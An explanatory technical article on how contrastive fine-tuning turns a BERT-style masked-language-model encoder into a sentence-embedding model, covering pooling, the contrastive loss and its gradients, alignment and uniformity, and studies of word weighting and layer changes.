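# How contrastive fine-tuning changes a masked-language-model encoder into a sentence-embedding model

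## What is a sentence-embedding model, and how is one made from a masked-language-model encoder?

A sentence-embedding model is a neural network that turns a text, such as a sentence or a paragraph, into a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. It is designed so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. Search systems use these vectors to find passages that answer a query, and analysts use them to group documents by topic.

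Many embedding models start as encoders, which are transformers in which every token (a word or a piece of a word) can attend to every other. An encoder gives one output vector per token. Developers first pretrain it by masked language modelling (MLM), in which it predicts words hidden from its input. They then fine-tune it, often briefly, on pairs of texts that belong together. The encoder is called the base model before fine-tuning and the fine-tuned model afterwards. *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training* (González-Márquez, Berens and Kobak, 2025) points out that newer embedding models increasingly start from decoders, the GPT-like networks in which a token can attend only to earlier tokens. Starting from an encoder is the older approach, and BERT is its standard example.

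The main reason to use one vector per text is speed. BERT can compare two sentences by reading them together, but every pair needs its own run. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) calculated that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences this way takes about 50 million runs, or 65 hours on one graphics processor. Computing 10,000 separate vectors took about five seconds, and comparing them took a fraction of a second.

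### One sentence through BERT-base

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described an encoder in two sizes. The smaller one, BERT-base, has 12 layers, 12 attention heads in each layer, 768 numbers in each token vector and about 110 million weights.

A tokenizer with a vocabulary of 30,000 words and word pieces splits the sentence "a man is playing guitar" into five tokens, one per word, because each word is common enough to be in the vocabulary whole. It adds a special CLS token at the start and a separator token at the end, so seven tokens enter the network. Each token's starting vector is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token, one for its position, and one for whether it belongs to the first or second text of a pair.

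From here each position carries a running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and every attention head and feed-forward layer reads from it and adds a result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write layer $\ell$ in two steps:

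$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{FF}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The attention step moves information between positions. Each head computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value for every token, each with 64 numbers in BERT-base. The weight that position $t$ gives to position $t'$ is

$$A_{t,t'} = \mathrm{softmax}_{t'}\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{64}}\right)$$

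where the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head averages the values with these weights, maps the result back to 768 numbers and adds it to the stream at position $t$. A head might, for example, copy information about "playing" into the stream at "guitar". Information can flow the other way just as easily, because an encoder does not hide later words from earlier ones. BERT-base has 144 such heads.

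The feed-forward step works on each position separately:

$$\mathrm{FF}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $W_1$ expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and $W_2$ maps the result back to 768. The 3,072 intermediate values are the layer's neurons.

These equations leave out normalisation, which matters in BERT. BERT almost exactly follows the original transformer described in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which normalises the stream after every addition. What an early head adds to the stream still reaches the output, but each later step rescales it. Reading the final vector as a sum of contributions is still useful if one remembers the rescaling.

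### The word-prediction head

After layer 12 there are seven vectors of 768 numbers, and during pretraining their job is to recover hidden words. The training procedure picks 15% of token positions at random. It replaces 80% of the picked tokens with a mask token and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% alone. Suppose it masks "guitar". The final vector $h$ at that position goes into the MLM head, an output module that gives a probability to every word in the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$. Ram, Bezalel and colleagues (2022), in *What Are You Token About?*, write it as

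$$P(i \mid h) = \frac{\exp\!\big(v_i^\top g(h)\big)}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{V}} \exp\!\big(v_j^\top g(h)\big)}$$

where $v_i$ is the static embedding of vocabulary item $i$, the vector it has before any context comes in, and $g$ is a small transform (in BERT, one fully connected layer and a normalisation). A word scores highly when its own vector lines up with $g(h)$. Pretraining thus shapes the final vectors so that, after $g$, they point towards the right word.

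Fine-tuning for embeddings normally discards this head. The new loss does not pass through it, so the head's function stays exactly as pretraining left it, as Ram and colleagues stress. Anyone who wants to read a fine-tuned model's vectors as words can use the base model's head. They need the whole head, including its table of word vectors, because the encoder also uses that table at its input and fine-tuning can alter the encoder's copy.

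### Pooling, and why raw BERT vectors did badly

A rule for making one text vector out of the token vectors is a pooling rule. Mean pooling averages them: $s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t h_t$, with $n = 7$ in the example. CLS pooling keeps the vector at the CLS position and drops the rest, sometimes after one more small layer. To compare two texts, one usually takes the cosine of the angle between their vectors,

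$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u^\top v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

All this can be done with a base model without further training, and people did use BERT that way, but the results were poor. Reimers and Gurevych took seven sets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity and measured how closely the cosine similarities matched the ratings in rank order (Spearman correlation, times 100). Averaged BERT outputs scored 54.81 and the CLS vector scored 29.19. GloVe, an older technique that gives each word the same vector in every context, scored 61.32 when its vectors were averaged. The low CLS score is less surprising than the averaged BERT score, because BERT's pretraining used the CLS vector only to judge whether one text followed another, and Devlin and colleagues had warned that it is not a meaningful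 sentence representation without fine-tuning.

The averaged BERT vectors did contain useful information, though. When Reimers and Gurevych trained a logistic regression classifier on the same vectors for tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review, averaged BERT scored 84.94 and averaged GloVe 81.52. They attribute the reversal to cosine treating all dimensions equally, while a trained classifier can give some more weight than others. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, so they look almost identical by that measure, but a classifier that uses only the second number separates them perfectly.

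This probably explains much of the gap, but perhaps not all of it, because the tasks differed as well as the readouts. Only one of the seven classification tasks used pairs of sentences (deciding whether one paraphrases the other), and on that task averaged BERT still scored lower than GloVe, 69.45 to 72.87, even with a trained classifier.

### Two training set-ups

Sentence-BERT, the model that Reimers and Gurevych built to fix this, uses siamese training: the same encoder, with the same weights, processes both texts of a pair. Pooling gives two vectors $u$ and $v$, and a small classifier sees both of them together with the absolute difference in each dimension:

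$$o = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_t\,(u,\; v,\; |u-v|)\big)$$

The labels come from natural language inference data, about a million sentence pairs that people have marked as entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), contradiction or neutral. Training minimises the cross-entropy between $o$ and the label, backpropagating the error through the classifier into the encoder. One pass over the data takes under 20 minutes. After training, $W_t$ is discarded, and users compare $u$ and $v$ by cosine similarity.

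It is a little odd that this works, because the training never computes a cosine. Reimers and Gurevych credit the difference term, $|u-v|$, which pulls similar pairs together dimension by dimension. With $u$ and $v$ alone, the score on a similarity benchmark was 66.04, and adding $|u-v|$ raised it to 80.78. Adding the product of the two vectors instead gave 77.44, so including some direct comparison between dimensions seems to matter more than which comparison is used.

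Most later models use a contrastive loss, which works on the cosine itself. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, take a batch of $N$ pairs with vectors $(h_i, h_i^+)$ and minimise, for each pair,

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i,\,h_i^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i,\,h_j^+)/\tau}}$$

This loss trains the model to pick out the partner of each text $i$ from among the partners of all the texts in the batch. The other texts' partners are called "in-batch negatives", and using them requires no extra encoding because they are already in the batch. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates close scores. González-Márquez and colleagues use 64 pairs and $\tau = 0.05$. If every cosine is the same, the model is guessing at random and the loss is $\log 64$, about 4.16. If the true partner has cosine 0.8 and the 63 others have 0.5, dividing by 0.05 turns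 the gap of 0.3 into 6. The true partner then gets about 400 times the weight of each other candidate, and the loss drops to about 0.15.

The two set-ups are similar. *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words* (Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023) treats Sentence-BERT's classification loss as roughly contrastive and analyses both kinds of model together. Dense retrievers, which are embedding models that place a query near the passages that answer it, also use contrastive training. They often have separate encoders for queries and passages, so one base model is fine-tuned into two.

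### Where the pairs come from

Some pairs come with labels. Gao and colleagues treat the two sentences in an entailment pair as partners and add the matching contradiction to the denominator of the loss as a "hard negative", a sentence that shares the topic but says something incompatible. Other developers pair questions with their answers, titles with abstracts, or papers with the papers they cite. The widely used model all-mpnet-base-v2 was trained on more than a billion such pairs.

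Pairs can also come from unlabelled text. The unsupervised version of SimCSE runs the same sentence through the encoder twice with dropout, a standard training technique that switches off a random tenth of the internal values. Each run switches off different values, so the two resulting vectors differ slightly, and these form the pair. The method scored 82.5 on a similarity benchmark, but only 43.6 when both runs switched off the same values. In that case the two vectors are identical and their cosine is always 1, so training can only push other sentences away.

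A third source is cropping, which takes two chunks from one document. González-Márquez and colleagues tested a version in which each chunk is two consecutive sentences, so the opening of an abstract might be paired with its middle.

Studies conflict on whether crops or dropout work better. Gao and colleagues scored 82.5 with dropout and 77.8 with the mildest cropping they tried. In a more recent and broader comparison, González-Márquez and colleagues trained the same base model on the same 24,000 abstracts both ways, and crops did better on 16 of 19 tasks, including all three similarity tasks. The results probably differ because the two groups cropped differently. Gao and colleagues trimmed a tenth or more off a text, which leaves most of its words in place, while González-Márquez and colleagues used two separate chunks, which can share a subject but few words. Two "contrastively fine-tuned"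 models may therefore have learned from quite different ideas of similarity, which matters to anyone studying what fine-tuning does inside the network.

### What it means for the encoder to change

Fine-tuning usually updates all of the encoder's weights, so in a trivial sense everything changes. A more informative description distinguishes changes in the weights, in the activations (the vectors the network computes on a given text), and in a component's causal effect, meaning how the output would differ without that component.

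A model's weights can change without changing its behaviour. If we double all the query weights of one attention head and halve its key weights, every product $q_t \cdot k_{t'}$ stays the same. The head attends as before and writes the same vectors, though the distance between the old and new weights would be large. Elhage and colleagues give a more general case. Setting normalisation aside, one could rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream, and this would change the activations as well as the weights but leave the model's behaviour intact.

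A component's activations can change even if its weights do not. If fine-tuning changes the weights of layer 2 but not those of layer 12, layer 12 still receives different inputs and so produces different outputs.

A component's causal role is its role in producing a particular output, so changing the output can change that role even when the weights and activations stay the same. Fine-tuning for embeddings changes the output before it updates any weights. Suppose the MLM head is removed from BERT-base before fine-tuning, and the CLS vector is used as the output instead. For "a man is playing guitar", the encoder's activations are the same as before. But what layer 12 writes at the other six positions no longer affects the output, whereas under word prediction it helped determine the predictions at those positions.

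Researchers can measure changes in weights by comparing the model's weight matrices before and after fine-tuning, and changes in activations by comparing the vectors the two versions produce for the same texts. They can test whether a component's causal role has changed by removing it from each version, or replacing its activation with the value from another run (activation patching), and observing the effect on the output.

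The linear probe is a very common tool for studying activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced it to examine what individual layers contribute. One freezes the network, collects its vectors $h$ at some layer, and trains a simple classifier $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$ to predict a property such as a word's part of speech. If the classifier does well, the layer holds that information in a form that a simple classifier can extract. Reimers and Gurevych's logistic regression was in effect a probe of the pooled vector.

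A probe cannot show whether the network uses the information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes an experiment that trained models on data in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property was no help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' vectors. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also notes that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. Belinkov also recommends comparing probes with controls, such as a probe trained on random labels, because a flexible classifier may just memorise its training examples. Linear probes are less prone to this.

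Causal claims about several components at once are usually claims about a circuit, which is a set of heads, feed-forward layers or smaller units, and the connections between them, that together produce a particular behaviour. Once a circuit has been identified, researchers can study how fine-tuning changed it. Fine-tuning reuses a component if the component keeps its function from the base model and that function now helps produce the embedding, and overwrites it if the component loses that function.

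Real cases may not fit either definition neatly. Barez and colleagues cite work on language models during pretraining in which an algorithm persisted while the components carrying it changed, and other work in which attention heads that continue repeated patterns gradually took on a different function. In the first case, a researcher comparing the model component by component would conclude that overwriting had occurred, although the model as a whole had lost nothing. Applying either label also requires comparing the encoder before and after fine-tuning. A study of only the fine-tuned encoder can show that a head matters to the embedding, but not whether it already did the same work before fine-tuning.

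## What does the contrastive loss reward, and which words gain weight?

The loss affects the encoder only through its gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if a similarity, a vector or a weight changed slightly. Tracing the gradient back from the similarities to the text vector and then to the tokens shows what training pushes the encoder to do.

### The gradient on each similarity

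Take one text, the anchor, and let $s_j$ be its cosine similarity with candidate $j$ in the batch. One candidate, marked $+$, is its true partner, and the others are negatives. If $p_j$ is the probability that the softmax gives candidate $j$, the contrastive loss from the previous section becomes

$$p_j = \frac{e^{s_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}}, \qquad \ell = -\log p_+ = -\frac{s_+}{\tau} + \log\sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}$$

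Differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_+} = \frac{p_+ - 1}{\tau}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_j} = \frac{p_j}{\tau} \quad \text{for each negative } j$$

Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the partner's similarity and lowers every negative's. Wang and Liu (2020) point out in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* that the upward push equals the downward pushes combined, because the probabilities sum to one.

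Suppose there are two negatives and the temperature $\tau$ is 0.05:

| | Partner | Negative 1 | Negative 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Probability | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Gradient | −6.7 | 4.9 | 1.8 |

The partner is already the most similar candidate, but the gradient is still large because the negatives are almost as similar. The loss pushes the first negative away 2.7 times as strongly as the second, although their similarities differ by only 0.05.

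If the negatives were at 0.30 and 0.10 instead, with the partner still at 0.95, the partner's probability would be 0.999998 and its gradient about −0.00005, roughly 145,000 times smaller. The loss depends only on the differences between the candidates' similarities, so adding the same amount to every similarity would leave it unchanged.

The gradient also depends on the number of negatives. In the earlier example with 64 pairs, where the partner has a similarity of 0.8 and the rest have 0.5, the gradient on the partner is −2.7. With only one negative at 0.5, it would be −0.05. *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) works through a similar case and concludes that no single temperature suits every number of negatives.

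### Temperature and the hardest negatives

The temperature controls how the loss divides its downward push among the negatives. In the table above, the closer negative gets 73% of the push. At a temperature of 1, it would get 51%, so the loss would push both negatives down almost equally.

Wang and Liu tested the extremes on image models. A loss that pushed all negatives away equally did clearly worse than the ordinary contrastive loss, but it became competitive when restricted to the most similar negatives. A model trained with a loss that used only the closest negative learned nothing useful. Very low temperatures also push apart items that are alike. If a batch contains "a man is playing guitar" and, in another pair, "someone plays a guitar", the loss treats the second sentence as a negative for the first and pushes it away especially hard because the two are similar.

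The focus on hard negatives also seems necessary for text encoders. Li, Zhang and Nie (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of Contrastive Sentence Representation Learning*, fine-tuned BERT-base with a loss that let them vary each part of the gradient separately. When they raised the temperature to 0.3, the hardest negative's share of the push and the score on a similarity benchmark both began to fall steeply. They also found that this share changes during training. At a temperature of 0.05, the hardest negative does not stand out at first, because base BERT's vectors all lie close together. It dominates only after training has spread them out.

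The fading gradient also helps. Li and colleagues used a loss that stops pushing a text once it is closer to its partner than to the nearest negative by a set margin, and scores fell as they raised the margin from 0.3 to 1. Their explanation is that people rate similarity on a graded scale, from 0 to 5, whereas too much pushing opens a wide gap between partners and all other texts.

### From the text vector back to the tokens

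For vectors of length one, Li and colleagues write the gradient on the anchor's vector as

$$\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial h_i} = \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{j \neq i} p_j\,(h_j^+ - h_i^+)$$

A training step moves the anchor towards its partner $h_i^+$ and away from each negative $h_j^+$ in proportion to that negative's probability. Because cosine similarity ignores length, only the part of this step that changes the vector's direction affects the similarity.

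What happens next depends on the pooling rule. Under mean pooling, all $n$ final token vectors count equally in the text vector $s$, so each receives the same gradient:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_t} = \frac{1}{n}\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s}$$

The final vector of each of the seven tokens in "a man is playing guitar" gets one seventh of the gradient on the text vector, so "guitar" gets no more than "is" or the separator token. The gradients start to differ between words as they pass back through the encoder, because attention weights and neuron activations differ by position.

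*On Isotropy, Contextualization and Learning Dynamics of Contrastive-based Sentence Representation Learning* (Xiao, Long and Al Moubayed, 2022) argues that mean pooling makes the minor tokens of a sentence become more like the important ones, because the average of all its tokens has to match the average of the paired sentence. This is plausible because the tokens of a sentence receive equal gradients, which push them all in the same direction. However, the argument is an interpretation of the trained models' geometry, and other mechanisms might produce the same pattern.

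With CLS pooling, the final CLS vector receives the whole gradient and the other six final vectors receive none, so gradient reaches the other tokens only through attention. In layer 12, a head at the CLS position attends to position $t$ with weight $A_{\mathrm{CLS},t}$, and the gradient flowing back to $t$ through that head is proportional to this weight. If the CLS position gives "guitar" zero weight in every head of layer 12, "guitar" gets no gradient from that layer. It can still get some indirectly if, say, "playing" attends to "guitar" in layer 8 and the CLS position attends to "playing" in a later layer. The feed-forward weights of layer 12 are applied at every position but get gradient only from the CLS position.

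Different pooling rules can lead to similar scores. Gao and colleagues compared several for SimCSE on a similarity benchmark. When they trained on labelled pairs, the CLS vector scored between 85.8 and 86.2, depending on how they used a small extra layer on top of it, and averaging the first and last layers scored 86.1. In the unsupervised version, scores varied slightly more, from 80.9 to 82.5, and the best result came from using the extra layer in training and removing it afterwards. Even when scores are equal, training may have changed different parts of the encoder, so a study of one pooling rule may not apply to another.

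### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, describe the overall effect of the loss with two measurements. Let $f(x)$ be the vector of text $x$, scaled to length one. Alignment is the average distance between partners, and uniformity measures how evenly the vectors of random texts spread over all directions. In the form that Gao and colleagues use, they are

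$$\ell_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x^+)}\,\lVert f(x)-f(x^+)\rVert^2, \qquad \ell_{\text{uniform}} = \log\, \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\; e^{-2\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert^2}$$

Lower values are better for both alignment and uniformity. The squared distance between two vectors of length one is $2 - 2\cos$, so partners with a cosine of 0.95 have an alignment of 0.1. Uniformity would be −0.4 if every pair of random texts had a cosine of 0.9, and −4 if every pair were at right angles. Vectors spread evenly over 768 dimensions also give about −4.

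Wang and Isola proved that as the number of negatives $M$ grows, the contrastive loss minus $\log M$ approaches

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,x^+)}\big[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x^-)^\top f(x)/\tau}\Big]$$

The first term is lowest when each text has the same vector as its partner, and the second when the vectors are evenly spread, if the encoder can achieve that. With a finite set of training texts, no encoder can reach both optima exactly, so in practice training compromises between them.

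Gao and colleagues measured alignment and uniformity every ten steps while training SimCSE. Base BERT started with good alignment but poor uniformity, because its vectors point in similar directions (anisotropy). Unsupervised training greatly improved uniformity and kept alignment steady. When they removed the dropout differences between the two copies of a sentence, uniformity still improved but alignment got much worse. Training on labelled pairs also improved alignment.

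Gao and colleagues conclude that starting from a pretrained model is crucial because it provides good initial alignment. This suggests that fine-tuning builds on similarities the base model already represents. But the base model's alignment is good partly because all its vectors are close together, including partners. Keeping partners close while everything else spreads out is harder, and the initial alignment score does not measure how much of that ability the base model already had.

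Wang and Isola also found that training directly on alignment and uniformity worked as well as the contrastive loss or better. But when Li and colleagues tried this with BERT-base, it averaged 62.62 over seven similarity datasets, against 76.25 for the contrastive loss. They then made three changes to the direct version. Stopping the push once a pair was well separated raised the score to 64.53, concentrating the push on hard negatives raised it to 77.39, and fixing the balance between pull and push raised it to 78.40. On seven classification tasks, the three changes together raised the average by only 0.7 points.

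The choice of task may therefore explain much of the disagreement. Vectors that give poor results when compared by cosine, such as the averaged BERT vectors, can still work well as input to a trained classifier. For similarity tasks, alignment and uniformity describe the result of training fairly well, but they leave out the concentration on hard negatives, which accounted for most of the difference in this experiment.

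### Why informative words might gain weight

To pick a text's partner out of a batch, an encoder has to represent whatever distinguishes that partner from the other candidates. The word "a" helps very little because nearly every English sentence could contain it. "Guitar" helps much more. Kurita and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem about a word's information gain, which measures how much the appearance of a word changes the expected frequencies of all the words in the sentence:

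$$\mathrm{KL}(w) = \sum_{w'} P_{\text{sent}}(w' \mid w)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{sent}}(w' \mid w)}{P(w')}$$

Here $P(w')$ is the frequency of word $w'$ in the whole corpus and $P_{\text{sent}}(w' \mid w)$ is its frequency in sentences that contain $w$. As an example, a corpus might have four sentences: "a man plays guitar", "a woman plays guitar", "a man rides horses" and "a woman rides horses". Four of its 16 words are "a", and each of the other six distinct words occurs twice.

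- Every sentence contains "a", so seeing it changes nothing and its information gain is 0.
- In the two sentences with "man", the frequency of "man" doubles from 1/8 to 1/4, "woman" disappears and the rest stay the same. The information gain is $\frac{1}{4}\log 2 \approx 0.17$.
- In the two sentences with "guitar", the frequencies of both "guitar" and "plays" double, while "rides" and "horses" disappear. The information gain is $\frac{1}{2}\log 2 \approx 0.35$.

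"Man" and "guitar" are equally common here, but "guitar" has twice the information gain because it also predicts the verb. Self-information, $-\log P(w)$, is a simpler quantity that depends only on how rare a word is, so it is 2.08 for both words.

The theorem applies to a simplified encoder. Each word has one fixed vector, the sentence vector is their mean, and a logistic function of the inner product of two sentence vectors gives the probability that they are partners. The proof has three steps:

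1. The inner product of two means is the average of the inner products of all pairs of words, one from each sentence. This gives a lower bound on the training objective that depends only on pairs of words.
2. Maximising that bound amounts to deciding whether two words come from the same sentence. This is how skip-gram, an older method for learning word vectors, is trained, if one treats the whole sentence as a word's context.
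3. For skip-gram, there is a known link between the length of a word's vector and its information gain: $\frac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 \approx \mathrm{KL}(w)$.

Longer vectors affect the direction of a mean more. The average of (3, 0) and (0, 1) is (1.5, 0.5), which has a cosine of 0.95 with the first vector and 0.32 with the second. So in this simplified encoder, the sentence vector points more towards the vectors of informative words, which are longer.

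The third step comes from *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* (Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira, 2022). Their derivation requires subtracting the average vector and rescaling the dimensions first, but they found that the raw squared length also follows information gain closely. In a corpus of 17 million words, a straight line accounted for 83% of the variation among words that occurred more than 1,000 times.

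The theorem relies on assumptions that simplify real embedding models. Kurita and colleagues list two, that similarity is the inner product instead of the cosine and that word vectors carry no context. They also assume that a text's partner is the same sentence, which fits unsupervised SimCSE but not training on entailment pairs. The theorem describes the optimum of a lower bound, which may differ from the optimum of the loss itself. BERT also normalises every token vector at the end of layer 12, which limits how much longer one can be than another. An informative word in BERT might therefore gain weight mainly through attention, which can copy its information to other positions. The theorem gives a reason to expect real encoders to favour informative words, but experiments have to test whether they do.

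### Measuring a word's weight with integrated gradients

Kurita and colleagues measured word weights with integrated gradients, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs. One chooses an uninformative baseline input $b$, moves in a straight line from $b$ to the real input $x$, and adds up the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big(b + \alpha(x-b)\Big)\,d\alpha$$

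For $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (2, 3), the gradient for $x_1$ rises steadily from 0 to 3 along the path. Its average is 1.5, so $x_1$ contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3. $x_2$ also contributes 3, and the two contributions add up to the output, 6. Multiplying each input by its gradient at the end point would instead give 6 for each, or 12 in total.

A sentence encoder takes in each word as a vector of 768 numbers and outputs 768 numbers, so each word has nearly 590,000 separate contributions, one for each pair of input and output numbers. To combine these into one weight per word, Kurita and colleagues take the square root of the sum of the squared contributions and divide it by the average for the sentence. A word of average influence has a weight of 1. Squaring removes the signs, so the weight measures how strongly a word affects the output vector, but not whether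 it makes two texts more or less similar. For the baseline, they replace every word with the padding token, which normally fills unused space in a batch.

### Word weights before and after fine-tuning

Kurita and colleagues calculated these weights for nine fine-tuned encoders and their three base models: BERT, RoBERTa (a later encoder with a similar design) and MPNet. They used 3,000 sentences from the STS benchmark, a set of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, and fitted a straight line predicting each word's weight from its information gain. The table gives results for six of the nine. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in weights that the line explains, and the slope is how much weight rises per unit of information gain. Both are multiplied by 100.

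| Base model and pooling | Fine-tuned model | $R^2$ before → after | Slope before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, CLS | Unsupervised SimCSE | 0.0 → 32.4 | 0.2 → 17.3 |
| BERT, CLS | Supervised SimCSE | 0.0 → 30.8 | 0.2 → 16.9 |
| BERT, mean | Sentence-BERT | 24.4 → 22.9 | 7.9 → 16.1 |
| RoBERTa, CLS | Unsupervised SimCSE | 2.0 → 29.7 | 5.0 → 17.5 |
| RoBERTa, mean | Sentence-BERT method | 4.2 → 31.4 | 5.5 → 24.0 |
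| MPNet, mean | all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.6 → 21.6 | −2.6 → 21.0 |

The slope rises in every row, and $R^2$ rises in every row except Sentence-BERT's. In "a man is playing guitar", unsupervised SimCSE gives "guitar" more weight than base BERT does, and gives "is" and the full stop less.

The Sentence-BERT exception matters because the first and third rows start from the same BERT weights. Changing the pooling rule from CLS to mean, with no training, raises $R^2$ from 0.0 to 24.4. The CLS vector is a poor summary of a sentence before fine-tuning, so its $R^2$ of 0.0 does not show that the encoder gave no extra weight to informative words. Some of the rise to 32.4 could come from fine-tuning the CLS position to collect information that was already present elsewhere.

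The exception also held on three other sets of sentences. From mean-pooled BERT to Sentence-BERT, $R^2$ fell from 32.4 to 23.6 on Wikipedia, from 29.5 to 24.8 on natural language inference data and from 28.6 to 24.0 on an older similarity dataset, while the slope roughly doubled each time. Fine-tuning thus made the weights rise more steeply with information gain, but also increased the variation that information gain does not explain. For BERT, fine-tuning seems to have strengthened an existing tendency more than it created a new one.

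Mean-pooled RoBERTa and MPNet, however, show almost no such tendency before fine-tuning and a clear one afterwards. Oyama and colleagues suggest why a base model might have it. In models trained to predict words, an output vector's length roughly tracks how far the predicted word probabilities depart from the average. But this relationship was also clear in RoBERTa, where mean pooling gives an $R^2$ of only 4.2, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

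A fairer comparison would measure every encoder with both pooling rules, before and after fine-tuning. Kurita and colleagues report each fine-tuned model only with the pooling rule it was trained for, so their results cannot show whether fine-tuning changed how the encoder weights words or only where that weighting is visible.

### How robust is the result?

The choice of attribution method affects the numbers at least as much as the choice of pooling. Kurita and colleagues repeated the test with SHAP, which estimates a word's contribution by replacing words with the mask token in many combinations. For unsupervised SimCSE on BERT, $R^2$ was 1.2 with SHAP, against 32.4 with integrated gradients. For Sentence-BERT, $R^2$ rose from 0.5 to 10.7 with SHAP, so it was no longer an exception. The largest rise was for all-mpnet-base-v2, from 0.7 to 30.8.

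Kurita and colleagues trust integrated gradients more than SHAP, because other researchers have questioned SHAP's reliability. But they tried only one baseline for integrated gradients, and the path from padding tokens to real words passes through inputs that the encoder was never trained on. SHAP also shows very little effect in unsupervised SimCSE, which is some evidence against the theory because that model's training pairs fit the theorem's assumptions best. Both methods support some increase in the weight of informative words across most models, but their estimates of its size differ.

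It is also unclear whether information gain is the right quantity. When Kurita and colleagues used self-information instead, $R^2$ for unsupervised SimCSE on BERT was 37.9, compared with 32.4 for information gain. The two quantities are hard to tell apart in a small corpus. Oyama and colleagues found that rare words have high measured information gain even when all the words in a corpus are randomly shuffled, because a few occurrences give a poor estimate of which words usually appear near a given word. Kurita and colleagues calculated information gain from about 3,000 sentences, so many of their values probably reflect rarity. Their results are consistent with an encoder that just gives rare words more weight, as older search methods did with explicit formulas.

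### Which pairs of words drive a similarity score?

A word can strongly affect a text's vector and still matter little to a particular comparison. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) extends integrated gradients to two texts at once. It assigns a contribution to every pair of tokens, one from each text, and the contributions add up to the similarity score. In one example, the model matched "not … good" in one sentence with "bad" in the other.

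They applied it to a fine-tuned MPNet and found that the highest contributions came mostly from nouns and verbs. This fits a preference for informative words, although part of speech is a much coarser measure of how informative a word is. The strongest 5% of token pairs added up to 77% of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points, so for many sentences they approximated the score poorly. Getting the standard deviation below 5% took at least 78% of the pairs, so an accurate score depends on most of the sentence.

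These findings cover only fine-tuned models. The exact method also requires some retraining, because it replaces the cosine with an inner product and shifts all vectors so that the baseline text's vector is zero. This lowered the fine-tuned MPNet's score on the similarity benchmark by 1.7 points. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a survey, describes a later approximate version that works on any existing model and whose results correlate well with those of the exact method. Researchers could run it on both mean-pooled BERT and Sentence-BERT to see which word pairs gained influence.

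A more direct test is to change the text and see what happens. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) inserts a token into one sentence of a pair and records the change in similarity:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{Sim}(s_1, s_2') - \mathrm{Sim}(s_1, s_2)$$

where $s_2'$ is the second sentence with the token added. The study uses this to search for tokens that raise similarity often and by a large amount, and it subtracts the token's own similarity to $s_1$ so that a real match in meaning does not count. Such a token would have a strong influence on the score without being informative, which neither information gain nor rarity would predict. Running the same insertions on the base model would show whether it already responded to the token in this way before fine-tuning.

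## Which layers change most?

Contrastive fine-tuning sends gradient to every layer of an encoder, but its effects appear mainly in the last few. The most direct evidence comes from González-Márquez and colleagues, who fine-tuned MPNet on crops from 24,347 abstracts submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They scored the output of every layer before and after fine-tuning. It is harder to tell how much of the change originates in the last layers, because a layer's output can change even if its weights don't.

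### The last layers of a base model

A base model's last layers prepare its predictions, so they may not be the best source of a text vector. Carlsson, Gogoulou and colleagues (2021) tested this on several pretrained models in *Semantic Re-tuning with Contrastive Tension*. They averaged the token vectors at each layer to get sentence vectors, then compared the cosine similarities of those vectors with human ratings of 1,379 sentence pairs. The layers nearest the output were often the worst. BERT and ELECTRA have almost the same architecture but different pretraining tasks, and their scores followed quite different patterns across the layers.

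Carlsson and colleagues concluded that pretraining biases the last layers towards the pretraining task. RoBERTa-base was an exception even though it was also pretrained to predict masked words, so masked-word prediction does not always have this effect.

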